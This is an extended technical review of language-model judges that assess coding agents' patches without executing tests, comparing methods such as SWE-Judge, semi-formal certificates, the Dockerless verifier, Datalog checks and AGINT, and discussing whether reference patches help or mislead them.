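Raghavendra and colleagues also used the scale without the maintainers' fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each repository and wrote a stand-in reference, and GPT-5 scored the 16 candidate patches against it. The top-scoring candidate passed the tests on 35.0% of tasks, only slightly more than the 33.2% for candidates chosen by comparing their text with each other. The stand-in may have been wrong, so the result is weak evidence about judges that are given a real fix.

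A probability allows a finer ranking and lets the user raise the cut-off when false acceptances are especially harmful. It can be calculated from the raw values of the two answer tokens, using the formula given earlier. Zeng and colleagues do this with a 9-billion-parameter model they trained. It reached an AUC of 78.3 on the Verified patches when given only the issue and the two patches. That is a little higher than GPT-5.4's score, but the comparison favours the trained model because a judge with a graded score usually gets a higher AUC than one that can only answer 0 or 1.

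Model providers don't always give access to token values. The alternative is to ask the model to write a probability, as the prompt in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* does. A written probability can be poorly calibrated, so it needs checking against known labels before use.

Another option is to ask several times and take the majority answer. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) does this for fixes to Linux kernel crashes. Gemini 3 Flash gets the agent's patch, the kernel developer's patch and the developer's note explaining it. It votes nine times on whether the patches are equivalent, and five votes decide. To count as equivalent, the patches must have the same structure and logic and may differ only in details such as variable names.

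The researchers compared this judge's verdicts with human verdicts on 79 patches from an earlier project. It accepted 20 of the 25 patches that people had called equivalent and 3 of the other 54, which gives 90% agreement and a kappa of about 0.76. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose Gemini 3 Flash for its score on these same patches, though the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.5, got only two fewer right. They give no result for a single vote, so it is unclear how much the voting helps. Voting can reduce random variation between answers, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

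The strict criterion probably makes the task easier, because the judge can compare the structure of two short patches without knowing much about the rest of the kernel. But it also makes the verdict less useful. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote fixes for 534 kernel bugs, 74% of the fixes stopped the crash, while only 20% also counted as equivalent to the developer's fix. Huang and colleagues conclude that the share of valid patches lies between these figures, which leaves more than half of the patches undecided.

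### Judging one hidden test at a time

Judges for patches are fairly new. A review by He and colleagues found 42 studies of language-model judges in software engineering up to August 2025, of which 27 evaluated generated code and only 5 evaluated patches. An early system, published by Yadavally and colleagues in January 2025, uses the maintainers' hidden tests instead of their fix, so those tests must exist even if nobody can run them.

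The judge, Claude 3 Opus, receives the candidate patch and the text of one hidden test at a time, and predicts whether that test would pass. The system predicts success for the patch only if the judge predicts that every test would pass. The researchers also widened the diff to include each changed function in full, since three lines of context are often too few to follow a value through the code. They evaluated the system on patches by one agent, Factory Code Droid, for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 Python tasks with small fixes.

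The judge predicted the results of single tests with 84.8% accuracy, but about 85% of the tests passed, so always predicting "pass" would have done as well. At first, the judge identified only 8.3% of failing tests. The researchers then had it state its confidence from 0 to 100 and treated low-confidence predictions on longer tests as failures, which raised the share to 10.3%.

Accuracy on whole patches was 71.4%. The paper's abstract gives 84.8%, but the results table lists that figure for single tests. The researchers emphasise F1, which combines the share of accepted patches that are correct with the share of correct patches that the judge accepts. The system easily beat every alternative they tried on F1. The error rates in the last two columns below follow from their published accuracy figures.

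| What the candidate was compared with | Accuracy | F1 | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hidden test separately | 71.4% | 82.1 | 82% | 5% |
| All hidden tests at once | 44.3% | 49.2 | 75% | 14% |
| The reference patch | 65.7% | 58.3 | 39% | 23% |
| The issue only | 35.3% | 47.6 | 91% | 6% |
| The reference patch, by embedding similarity | 31.3% | 47.7 | 100% | 0% |

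However, the F1 scores are not comparable, because F1 rises with the share of correct patches and the rows imply different shares. The figures in the first row are possible only if about 69% of the patches were correct, while the other four rows imply 31%, which matches the share of tasks the agent solved. All five rows are supposed to describe the same patches, and the paper does not explain the difference. A judge that accepted every patch would have an F1 of 81.6 if 69% were correct, almost the same as the winning system's 82.1, and 47.7 if 31% were correct.

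The error rates are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on the mix of patches. By that measure, the judge that saw the reference patch was the best of the five at telling correct patches from wrong ones. The paper concludes that hidden tests work better as a reference than the maintainers' fix, but its figures don't support this, at least for a model as old as Claude 3 Opus. They suggest that this model tended to approve any patch it was shown, and that seeing a reference patch made it more likely to reject one.

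### Averaging several prompts

Zhou and colleagues' system, SWE-Judge, tries to get more out of a weak model by asking it the question in several ways. It uses GPT-4o mini with five strategies:

1. Rate the candidate's correctness directly, either with or without the reference.
2. Give a rating, then check the reasons for it and adjust the rating if they were wrong.
3. Rate how far the candidate and the reference are equivalent in behaviour.
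4. Write tests from the issue and the reference, then judge by reading whether the candidate would pass them.
5. List the properties that make the reference correct, then check whether the candidate has them.

Each strategy gives a score from 0 to 100. The first has two versions, so there are six prompts and 57 possible combinations of two or more. The system tries every combination on 10 patches with known human ratings, keeps the one whose scores best match those ratings, and averages the scores from its prompts on the rest of the dataset.

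On the 189 repair patches, SWE-Judge's correlation with the human ratings was 77.5. With the same model, a bare instruction to assign a correctness score gave only 34.7, worse than METEOR's 39.6, so a poor prompt can cancel the advantage of using a language model. Averaging all the prompts without choosing a team gave 61.0, and choosing the team on ten labelled patches added the other 16.5 points. Labelling ten patches takes little work, and people could do it for a project without tests. But picking the best of 57 teams on ten examples depends a lot on luck, and on one of the other three datasets the choice made almost no difference.

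SWE-Judge agreed with individual developers slightly more than they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.67 compared with 0.60. However, the patches came from a 2019 dataset that predates coding agents. On difficult programming-contest problems, where test results were the standard, SWE-Judge's average correlation fell to 43.0, though none of the simpler measures exceeded 16.

### What has improved since

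Most of the improvement since these two systems seems to have come from stronger models. Claude 3 Opus, given the reference patch and an ordinary diff, accepted 77% of correct patches and rejected 61% of wrong ones, for an average of 69%. GPT-5.4's corresponding average on SWE-bench Verified was 76%, without elaborate prompting. The 7-point gain is only a rough estimate, because the patches were different and GPT-5.4 could also read the issue. In an experiment by Ugare and Chandra, covered in the next section, one call to Claude Opus 4.5 was 86% accurate, compared with 73% for `difflib` with its best cut-off.

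Prompts have improved too, mainly by specifying which differences count, as in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. It is less clear whether asking the model in five ways, as SWE-Judge does, still helps. Zhou and colleagues expected a stronger model to improve SWE-Judge's results. But a model that reasons at length before answering may check its reasoning without being told to, and combining the five answers would then add little.

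### Facts that are in neither patch

The issue and the patches do not contain the answers to some questions, so rewording the prompt cannot settle them. Zeng and colleagues give two examples: whether the failing code calls the changed function, and whether a different implementation fits with the modules around it.

The first kind of missing fact concerns *callers*, the other parts of a program that use the changed code. Suppose the agent's new pattern in `parse_duration` allows a space before each number, and another function in the library uses the same pattern to replace durations in log messages with a placeholder. Before the patch, that function turned `"waited 5m"` into `"waited [time]"`. Now it produces `"waited[time]"`, because the pattern also matches the space. The maintainer's fix doesn't change the pattern, so it doesn't affect the log messages. A judge that reads only the two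 diffs has no evidence that the second function exists.

A judge can also misread a name that is defined outside the patch. Suppose another candidate adds up the seconds with `sum(parts)`. Python has a built-in `sum`, but if the same file defines its own function with that name, Python uses the file's version, which is called *shadowing*. A diff with three lines of context doesn't show a definition 200 lines above the change, so the call looks normal.

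Libraries are a third difficulty. If a candidate passes the text to an outside package that parses durations, the result for `"1h 30m"` may depend on which version the project has installed. Neither patch shows the version unless one of them changes it.

Including more of the surrounding code helps only if the missing fact is nearby. When Yadavally and colleagues widened the diffs to whole functions for the judge that saw the reference patch, its accuracy went from 65.7% to 65.0%. A model can sometimes supply the missing fact from memory, since its training data probably included much of Django or matplotlib. That data doesn't include a company's private code, so single-call judges may do worse there than on these public benchmarks.

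## What changes when the judge can read the repository?

A judge that can open the project's files can look up facts that neither patch contains. In the `parse_duration` library, it could search for other uses of the pattern and find the function that replaces durations in log messages. An *agentic judge* does this in a loop. The model requests a command, such as one that searches text or opens a file. A program runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to choose the next command. The judge needs a copy of the files but no working environment, because it never runs the project's code.

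Repository access helps only if the judge looks up the code it needs to check. A judge that mistakes `sum` for Python's built-in function is unlikely to search for another definition. Researchers have therefore tried to guide the search by giving the judge either a form to complete before it answers or a list of questions to investigate.

### A certificate for every verdict

At Meta, Ugare and Chandra gave the judge a template laid out like a mathematical proof, which it fills in with ordinary language. They call the method *semi-formal reasoning* and the completed template a *certificate*. The template opens with the definition of equivalence modulo tests, and the judge then works through five parts:

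1. The premises state what each patch changes and what the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests check.
2. The test traces predict, for each fail-to-pass test, whether it passes with the first patch and whether it passes with the second, with a reason taken from the code. Pass-to-pass tests need a trace only if the patches could affect them differently.
3. The edge cases cover unusual inputs, but only those that the existing tests use.
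4. The counterexample is a named test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. A judge that wants to answer "equivalent" must instead argue that no such test exists.
5. The conclusion lists the predicted outcomes, applies the definition and answers yes or no.

One of their examples, django-13670, shows what the template can add. Django formatted two-digit years incorrectly for years before 1000, and the judge had to compare two fixes. The first returns `format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]`, which appears to pad the year to four digits and keep the last two. The second returns `'%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)`, which divides the year by 100 and pads the remainder to two digits. For the year 476, both seem to give `"76"`. Without the template, the judge reasoned this way and wrongly called the patches equivalent.

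With the template, the judge checked where `format` comes from. This file defines its own `format` at line 340, which expects a date and hides the built-in function. This is the shadowing problem from the `sum(parts)` example, in a real project. When `format` receives the number 476 and the text `"04d"`, it interprets the `d` as the day of the month. A number has no day, so the code raises an error. The judge correctly answered that the patches are not equivalent, naming `test_year_before_1000` as a test that fails with the first patch and passes with the second.

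The certificate in this example has headings for function definitions and framework behaviour that the published template lacks. The judge probably used a more detailed version of the template, so it is hard to tell which instruction led it to the local `format`.

The judge can still skip cases or make unsupported claims when it uses the template, although Ugare and Chandra write that the template prevents this. No program checks the certificate, so a model can write a guess on the line meant for a trace. Some of the judge's remaining errors arose this way, when it assumed what a function did without reading it.

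### How much the template helped

On 170 curated pairs of patches, the template raised an agentic judge's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the judge took 2.8 times as many steps.

A second experiment is closer to the task of grading an agent. Ugare and Chandra took patches that an agent running Gemini 3 Pro had written for SWE-bench Verified, and drew a random sample of 100 that passed the tests and 100 that failed. The judge compared each with the reference patch. Its accuracy against the execution labels was:

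| What the judge could do | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue and patches in one call | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Also read the changed files in full | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Explore the repository, without the template | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Explore the repository, with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

The `difflib` ratio reached 73%, with a cut-off chosen on these same patches.

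Access to the repository did not by itself help Opus 4.5, which judged 174 of the 200 patches correctly when it could explore freely and 175 when it had only the changed files. The paper takes the single-call results as confirmation that many patches require reading code beyond the patch, but the Opus figures suggest that reading it is not enough. Adding the template raised Opus's total to 186. Sonnet 4.5 gained a little from exploring and much more from the template, which brought it almost level with Opus.

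Some of this gain may come from taking more steps. Opus took about 38 steps per patch with the template and 20 without it, while Sonnet took 43 and 21. Ugare and Chandra did not test a judge that had to take as many steps without filling in a template. With only 200 patches, the 93% accuracy also has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. The paper reports only accuracy for these patches, so the 14 errors could be mostly false acceptances or mostly false rejections, and the difference would matter a great deal to anyone using the verdicts in training.

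The template helped less consistently on other tasks. When Ugare and Chandra asked both models questions about code, it raised Opus's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but Sonnet's only from 84.2% to 84.8%. When the models had to find the faulty lines behind 90 Java bugs, Opus found all of them within five guesses for 47.8% of the bugs with the template and 43.3% without it. Sonnet did slightly worse with it. In one of the code questions, Opus traced five functions to decide whether a check for a missing folder was needed. It missed a constructor that already handled the case and wrongly concluded that the check was needed, but the long trace made the answer look well supported.

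The judge could read the fail-to-pass tests, so it knew which inputs to trace. This is the most important limit on the 93%. In django-13670, the test's name alone points to years before 1000, whereas a judge without the tests would have to think of such a year itself. The tests also contain any requirement that the issue leaves out, such as the exact wording of pandas' warning.

Ugare and Chandra acknowledge that the method depends on the tests, and say that their next section extends it to cases without tests. But that section is about finding faulty lines, and neither it nor the appendices report an accuracy for judging patches without test code.

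### Questions before the verdict

Zeng and colleagues designed the Dockerless verifier for that missing case. It receives the issue, the reference patch, the candidate patch and a copy of the repository, but not the hidden tests that determine the execution label. It produces a score in three stages.

First, a model reads the issue and the reference patch and notes the type of fault, the situation in which it occurs and what a successful fix must achieve. It then writes two to four questions whose answers should help to tell a correct fix from a wrong or partial one. Each question belongs to one of four categories. For `parse_duration`, the questions might be where the function splits the text into numbers and units (location), which kinds of spacing it should accept (behaviour), which existing tests call it (test evidence) and which other code relies on its result (edge cases).

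Next, a separate copy of the model investigates each question. These *sub-agents* run in parallel. Each can search and read files with ordinary shell commands, one per turn, but may not change anything. Its instructions are to look first for tests that show the correct behaviour, then for the place where the fault occurs, then for the surrounding code, and last for documentation. It finishes with a direct answer, its main findings, and the files and line numbers that support them.

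Finally, the model reads the issue, both patches and all the answers, and returns 0 or 1. The score is calculated from the raw values of these two tokens, using the same formula as for a single-call judge.

The sub-agents receive the issue, the reference patch and their question, but neither they nor the model that writes the questions is shown the candidate. This should prevent a plausible candidate from influencing what the sub-agents look for, and the same answers could in principle be reused for every candidate on an issue. But it also means that nothing directs the sub-agents to code that only the candidate affects. In django-13670, the working fix contains no call to `format`, so if it were the reference, a sub-agent would have no particular reason to check what `format` means in that file. The same problem arises with the log-message function in the `parse_duration` library, because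 only the agent's patch changes the pattern that this function uses. The model has no tools in the final stage, so it cannot look these things up when it reaches the verdict. A broad question about side effects might still happen to lead a sub-agent to the relevant code.

### Training the verifier on execution labels

All three stages use one model, which Zeng and colleagues trained from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They began with candidate patches from SWE-Gym and Multi-SWE-RL, two collections in which tests had already shown whether each patch was correct. A larger model, GLM-5, acted as teacher, writing the questions, searching the repository and giving a verdict for each patch.

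The researchers kept the record of an investigation only if its verdict matched the execution label. This is *rejection sampling*, in which a model produces many attempts and a filter discards the bad ones. They also removed investigations with fewer than 4 or more than 30 turns, and allowed at most four wrong patches for each correct one. The remaining records covered 3,700 issues. The small model then learned to reproduce the teacher's text token by token, including the searches and the verdicts.

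The trained verifier needs no tests, but its training depended on tests from thousands of issues in other projects. A company could use it on private code without building an environment, if what the verifier learned from public projects also applies there.

The filter checks only the final verdict, so bad reasoning can enter the training data when it leads to the right answer. On a balanced set of patches, a teacher that guessed would pass about half the time. The paper nevertheless argues that the filter teaches the verifier to reason toward the right answer instead of learning from lucky matches. The labels are also flawed. Zhang and colleagues found that many SWE-Gym tasks have a test that rejects correct fixes. When such a test fails a correct patch, the filter keeps the teacher's record only if the teacher also rejected the patch. Some of the verifier's training examples may therefore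 have taught it to reject patches for details that the issue never mentioned.

### What the questions contributed

Zeng and colleagues compared Dockerless with two groups of judges on the 776 patches described earlier, half of them correct. One group was the four large models that answered a single prompt, and the table below includes the best one on each set. The other was four openly available verifiers that other researchers had trained: the SWE-Gym Verifier, the R2E-Gym Verifier, the OpenHands Critic and the DeepSWE Verifier. The AUC values, again multiplied by 100, were:

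| Judge | Saw the reference patch? | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | Yes | 81.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Yes | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | Not stated | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| R2E-Gym Verifier | Not stated | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| SWE-Gym Verifier | Not stated | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| OpenHands Critic | Not stated | 48.6 | 52.2 |

The paper's main result is a lead of 14.3 points over the strongest open-source verifier, the DeepSWE Verifier. The lead is hard to interpret because the paper does not say whether any of the four trained verifiers saw the reference patch. If they didn't, much of the lead could come from seeing the reference patch rather than from exploring the repository.

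The large models did see the reference, so they make a fairer comparison. Dockerless leads them by 5.1 points on Verified and 8.2 on the multilingual set, with a model that is probably far smaller. But the large models could answer only 0 or 1, which again favours Dockerless. The paper gives no result for a large model that returned a graded score, or for one that explored the repository as Dockerless does. GLM-5 explored repositories this way as the teacher, but the paper does not report how often its verdicts were right before the filter removed the wrong ones.

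Varying the number of questions gives a better estimate of how much reading the repository helps. With only the issue and patches, the trained model's AUC on Verified was 78.3. Four questions raised it to 81.0. The AUC was lower with six questions (79.6) and eight (80.3), perhaps because the extra answers repeated earlier ones or were irrelevant.

So about 2.7 points seem to come from the investigation. With 250 correct and 250 wrong patches, an AUC near 80 has a standard error of roughly 2 points. Comparing results on the same patches is more precise, but the way the AUC fluctuates between four and eight questions suggests that a good part of the difference could be noise. The comparison may also favour the questions, because the model had learned to judge with answers and had none in the zero-question test. Zeng and colleagues did not repeat the test on the multilingual set, where the large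 models did worst and facts from the repository might matter more.

The paper illustrates the benefit with the matplotlib patch that wrote its condition inline instead of adding a helper variable. The issue concerned the colour of the small text that shows a shared offset or multiplier beside an axis. The DeepSWE Verifier scored this correct patch only 0.035, while Dockerless scored it 0.996. According to the paper, the sub-agents' evidence confirmed that the fix covers both the horizontal and the vertical axis, and that the text still takes its colour from the tick marks unless the user sets a separate one. Since the sub-agents don't see the candidate, they presumably found where the fix was needed, and the final stage checked the candidate against that. The example illustrates the design but is weak evidence that the investigation mattered, because the paper does not give the score the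 same model would have assigned without any questions.

With an AUC of 81.0, the judge still ranks about one pair of patches in five in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues' models trained with its scores did nearly as well as models trained with test results, so a judge with this many errors can still be useful in training. The difference between 81.0 and the 93% for semi-formal reasoning doesn't show that the template is better, because the first figure is an AUC and the second an accuracy, the patches differ, and only the semi-formal judge could read the hidden tests.

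### Letting a program check the conclusion

In both designs a model decides the verdict, and a model can collect good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. FEAGENT avoids this by leaving the last step to fixed rules. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system from Google that does something similar with the model's explanation.

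The system first has a model search the code and explain whether two versions of a program are equivalent. A second call to the model translates the relevant code into facts in Datalog, a simple logic language. For example, if line 6 of a program sets `d` to `foo(a)`, the facts record that line 6 defines `d`, uses `a`, and applies the function `foo` to `a`. Other facts cover how values pass between lines and which conditions control which lines. The model often leaves facts out, so the system prompts it up to five times for any that are missing.

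Soufflé, a program that evaluates Datalog, then applies a fixed rule to determine whether the two versions are equivalent. Every variable that matters at the end of either version must have an equivalent variable at the end of the other. Soufflé has no information about what `foo` does and treats two function calls as equal only if they have the same name and equivalent inputs.

This caution caught some mistakes. In one pair of C++ programs, the first runs a block of code if `has_value()` is true, and the second runs it if `IsEmpty()` is false. The model called the programs equivalent because functions with those names are opposites by convention. It gave the same answer even after seeing their definitions, although `has_value()` checks whether an object is present and `IsEmpty()` checks whether its contents take up zero bytes. An object can be present and still have no contents. Soufflé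 concluded that the programs were not equivalent because the function names differed.

Sistla and colleagues tried the system on 20 pairs with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was wrong on eight of them, and the check caught the six in which the model had judged two different programs equivalent. In the other two, both the model and the check judged equivalent programs different because the model had not fetched a function's definition. The check also overruled three correct answers. In one of these, the only change was from a `switch` statement to equivalent `if` statements.

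Soufflé rejected all 12 non-equivalent pairs but accepted only 3 of the 8 equivalent ones. The sample is small, and the researchers chose 15 of the 20 pairs because their set of facts could describe them fully.

Such a strict check would reject most independently written patches. The two versions in each pair were nearly identical, with a swapped condition or a changed call. The two `parse_duration` fixes use different operations, so Soufflé would call them inequivalent even if the inputs were limited to well-formed durations. The method could help question a judge's acceptance of a candidate that closely resembles the reference, but it is of little use when the agent solved the problem in its own way.

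The check is also incomplete. An explanation is right only if the code supports the facts and the facts support the conclusion, and Soufflé tests only the second condition. The model supplies the facts, and Sistla and colleagues leave it to future work to compare them with facts that a compiler or another analysis tool extracts from the code. If the model misreads a line, a wrong conclusion can therefore pass the check.

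### Rules for reaching a verdict

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies fixed rules while the judge is still working. Its system, AGINT, builds on Ugare and Chandra's certificate. The model proposes entries one at a time. The *harness*, an ordinary program that surrounds the model and runs its tools, determines whether to admit each entry and whether the certificate is complete enough for a verdict.

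The harness grades each part of the certificate. A part is *open* when it has no entry, *filled* when it contains only the model's prose, and *cited* when the entry points to a file and line that exist. The highest grade, *witnessed*, requires the harness itself to run code and observe the result, so no part can receive it when nothing can be executed.

Let *E* be the set of admitted entries. When the harness admits a new entry *a*, the set becomes *E* ∪ {*a*}. A refused entry leaves *E* unchanged. No step removes entries, so the model can't drop an inconvenient finding. The harness allows the model's proposed verdict only if *E* meets the requirements for that verdict. This decision depends on which entries *E* contains, not on their order, so someone else can check it later without running the model. When He and colleagues shuffled the entries of recorded certificates 25 times, the decision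 was the same every time.

For patches, the model examines a sample of the tests. For each one, it must cite the code it analysed and record whether the test would pass. If it records a failure, the harness permits only a rejection. To accept a patch, the model must also argue the strongest case against its own verdict, confirm that each test it expects to pass exists, re-examine the outcome it is least sure of, and account for the tests it did not trace. A run that ends without a permitted verdict counts as wrong.

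These rules would stop a judge from accepting a patch after predicting that a test will fail, but they can't stop it from predicting the wrong outcome. The citation rule requires only that the cited line exist, not that it support what the model wrote about it. In django-13670, a judge could satisfy this rule by citing the line with `format` and still predict a pass without looking at the local definition.

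### The same template on newer patches

He and colleagues compared AGINT with a plain agent and with an agent that filled in an unenforced certificate in the style of Ugare and Chandra. All three could read the repository and the test code but were not given the reference patch, so the results apply to reference-free judges. The patches came from benchmarks whose repositories are newer than the models, so the models are less likely to have memorized the real fixes.

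One set contained 64 correct and 64 wrong patches from SWE-bench-Live. Most came from issues that some agents had solved and others had not, so guessing how hard an issue was would have helped the judge little. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 figures. The AGINT counts are rounded averages of three runs, and the others come from single runs.

| Model and method | Wrong patches rejected (of 64) | Correct patches accepted (of 64) | Accuracy |
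|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain agent | 29 | 60 | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, certificate | 28 | 60 | 68.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, AGINT | 35 | 55 | 70.8% |
| GLM-5, plain agent | 10 | 60 | 54.7% |
| GLM-5, certificate | 11 | 57 | 53.1% |
| GLM-5, AGINT | 28 | 52 | 63.0% |

The certificate without enforcement did no better than the plain agent for either model. With it, Opus 4.8 rejected fewer than half of the wrong patches, although it is newer than the model that reached 93% in Ugare and Chandra's experiment. The missing reference patch, the harder selection of patches, and the loss of any help from memory could each account for much of the difference, but nobody has varied these one at a time. The rerun also gave the judge only one patch, while the original template compares two. Even so, the result is a good reason not to expect 93% from the template on a new project.

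With AGINT, GLM-5 rejected nearly three times as many wrong patches, but it also rejected about eight more correct ones. Extra working time does not seem to explain the change, because the score held up when the researchers limited AGINT to the number of turns the plain agent had used. With AGINT, Opus 4.8 correctly accepted about five fewer patches and correctly rejected about six more, which hardly changes its accuracy but could suit a user who worries most about false acceptances. He and colleagues claim no effect for Opus on this set.

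They also tested which parts of AGINT helped GLM-5. The agent with the unenforced certificate had an F1 score of 0.268, with rejection as the positive class. Keeping the entries visible to the model and listing the unfinished parts raised this to 0.301, and AGINT's own certificate and rules raised it to 0.383. The complete system, which also adds requirements for acceptance and clears old search results once the model has recorded its evidence, scored 0.543. The experiment does not separate the effects of these last two changes, but the added requirements seem the more likely cause of the gain, given how readily these models approve patches.

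AGINT helped GLM-5 much less on a harder set of 200 patches from DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark of long programming tasks that is unrelated to the DeepSWE Verifier. GLM-5 was right on 50.7% of the patches with AGINT and 48.5% without it, where guessing would give 50%. AGINT raised Opus 4.8 from 65.5% to 71.0%, and the unenforced certificate alone raised it to 69.0%. Part of AGINT's gain on this set may come from an extra rule for this benchmark, which made the model re-examine the test that demanded the most exact match. The researchers added the rule after studying the benchmark, and they say its effect still needs to be confirmed on new patches.

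## Does the reference patch help or mislead the judge?

An issue usually describes a symptom, while the reference patch shows what the maintainers thought was causing it. Suppose a second function in the `parse_duration` library has the same trouble with spaces, and the maintainers fixed both. The user who reported the crash had no way of knowing about the second function. A judge given the reference patch can infer that a candidate that fixes only one function is probably incomplete.

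Tests can miss this kind of omission. *Veritas* (2026) describes a check of DeepSWE's hand-written test suites, in which researchers removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch and reran the tests. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one shortened patch still got full marks. Some of those blocks may have been unnecessary, but a judge with the full reference could at least detect that something was missing.

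The reference is also one author's solution, with that author's habits and mistakes. The maintainer's version of `parse_duration` accepts the input `"1 0m"`, which is probably a typo, so the agent's version may be better because it rejects it. A judge that assumes the reference is correct would have reason to count that rejection against the agent.

One task in *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, was to make a validation function accept text stored in binary form. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 did this and kept the existing rule for text stored as a list of characters. The original tests rejected all three because the patches did not convert the text the way the reference author chose. A judge that treats the reference as a list of requirements could wrongly reject such patches for the same reason.

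### The same patches with and without a reference

A direct test would have one model judge the same patches twice, once with the issue alone and once with the issue and the reference. Nobody seems to have published such a test for coding agents' patches. Zeng and colleagues gave their Dockerless verifier the reference in every test. Yadavally and colleagues came closer with Claude 3 Opus, which accepted far fewer wrong patches when given the reference instead of the issue, but also rejected more correct ones. However, they never gave it both together, and the model is now very old.

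In a newer study, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, three reference-free judges (Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol) judged patches by 35 agents on 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They saw only the repository's name, the issue and the patch. For the median agent, they accepted 66%, 66% and 40%, respectively, of the patches that had failed the tests. GPT-5.5 then judged a sample of 489 of these patches with access to the reference patch, the maintainers' test changes and the tests that had to pass. It did not see the test results or the earlier verdicts.

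The sample included 175 failing patches that at least two of the three judges had accepted. GPT-5.5 rejected 134 of them (77%) and accepted 41. For 18 of those 41, it reported that the tests might require more than the issue did. The sample also included 175 passing patches that most of the judges had rejected, and GPT-5.5 accepted 89 of these (51%). All three judges had agreed with the tests on 139 patches, and GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests on only 4 of these.

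This looks like a large benefit, mainly in reducing false acceptances, but the reference may explain only part of it. GPT-5.5 is a different model, and it could also read the test changes. The researchers picked the two groups of 175 because the first judges had disagreed with the tests on them, so any second judge that made different mistakes would have corrected some of those verdicts, even without a reference.

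*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a cleaner comparison, but its judge assesses training tasks instead of patches. The judge explores the repository, can run commands, and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The researchers compared its answers with human labels, first without the reference patch and then with it. They reported *precision*, the share of the judge's positive answers that are right, and *recall*, the share of actual positives that it finds.

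The reference patch raised the judge's recall from 78.7% to 87.2% and lowered its precision from 78.7% to 75.9% when the judge assessed whether the tests match the instructions. These percentages are consistent with a set of 47 positive cases, of which the judge found 37 without the patch and 41 with it, while making three more false positives. Recall fell from 85.7% to 83.1% when the judge assessed whether the instructions are clear. Plausibly, seeing the solution makes it harder to judge whether the instructions gave enough information, though a change this small could be chance.

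*MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that its judge stayed accurate on short programming exercises without any reference code. But such exercises usually state their requirements much more fully than a GitHub issue does, so a reference adds less.

### What Google's engineers disagreed about

A reference fix does not settle what a correct patch must do, even for experienced engineers. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, studied bugs found in Google's code by *sanitizers*, which are tools that watch a running program for faults such as reading memory that was never given a value. For each of five bugs, three of the researchers read the report and the accepted fix, and each wrote a rubric of what a valid fix had to do. They then judged 52 patches, all of which made the failing test pass.

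The raters' verdicts had a kappa of only 0.31, using a version of the measure for more than two raters. They interpreted the causes of the bugs differently and disagreed about unnecessary changes and requirements beyond correct behaviour.

The raters then judged the patches again with each other's rubrics. Agreement was between 0.53 and 0.84 when two people used the same rubric, but between 0.35 and 0.49 when one person used two different rubrics, so the rubric mattered more than the person. Three new raters who used rubrics that the first raters had worked out together reached an agreement of 0.66.

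Writing a rubric for every bug is slow, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft rubrics for 50 bugs, using each bug's description and reference fix. Each draft gave the cause of the bug, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. One engineer then edited each draft, and a second checked the edits.

They changed 44 of the 50 drafts (88%), and the median change was 14% of the text. They deleted material from 39 drafts and added material to only 3. In 10 drafts, they removed or loosened requirements that fitted the reference fix so closely that they would have excluded other correct fixes. In 31, they removed unnecessary demands, such as for a minimal change or for added tests. They also corrected factual errors in 9.

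Tests that a model writes from a reference can also be tied to the reference's particular behaviour. Yu and colleagues designed their method for strengthening SWE-bench Verified to avoid this, but when they inspected the new tests, they found the problem in 53 of 500 tasks and had to revise or remove the affected tests, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recounts. Dockerless's questions also come from the issue and the reference, and nobody has reported how many of them have this problem.

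### The rubric compared with the raw reference

Shi and colleagues then tested the revised rubrics on 115 patches for 48 of the bugs. The judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw the bug description, the patch and the revised rubric, but not the reference fix. Three human raters used the same rubrics and discussed disagreements until they reached a verdict. They called 44 patches valid and 71 invalid, although every patch had made the failing test pass.

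The human raters agreed on 81 patches before any discussion. On these, the judge had a kappa of 0.75 with the human verdict, a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.94. On all 115 patches, kappa fell to 0.57, precision to 0.65 and recall to 0.93. The judge wrongly accepted 22 patches, and the human raters had disagreed about 14 of them.

Section 6.3 of the paper reports the judge's results when it was given the reference fix instead of a rubric. The table also includes the unedited drafts. The error counts in the last two rows follow from the published precision and recall.

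| What the judge saw besides the bug and the patch | Invalid patches accepted (of 71) | Valid patches rejected (of 44) | Kappa, all patches | Kappa, unanimous patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised rubric | 22 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Draft rubric | 19 | 15 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Reference fix | 29 | 7 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The judge mainly erred by accepting invalid patches when it had the raw reference, but it rejected a third of the valid ones when it had the draft rubric. This suggests that seeing the reference did not make the judge very strict about alternatives, but turning the reference into a list of requirements did. The paper attributes the rejections to drafts that fitted the reference too closely. Superfluous demands probably contributed at least as much, because they were three times as common in the drafts and can also make a judge reject a working fix.

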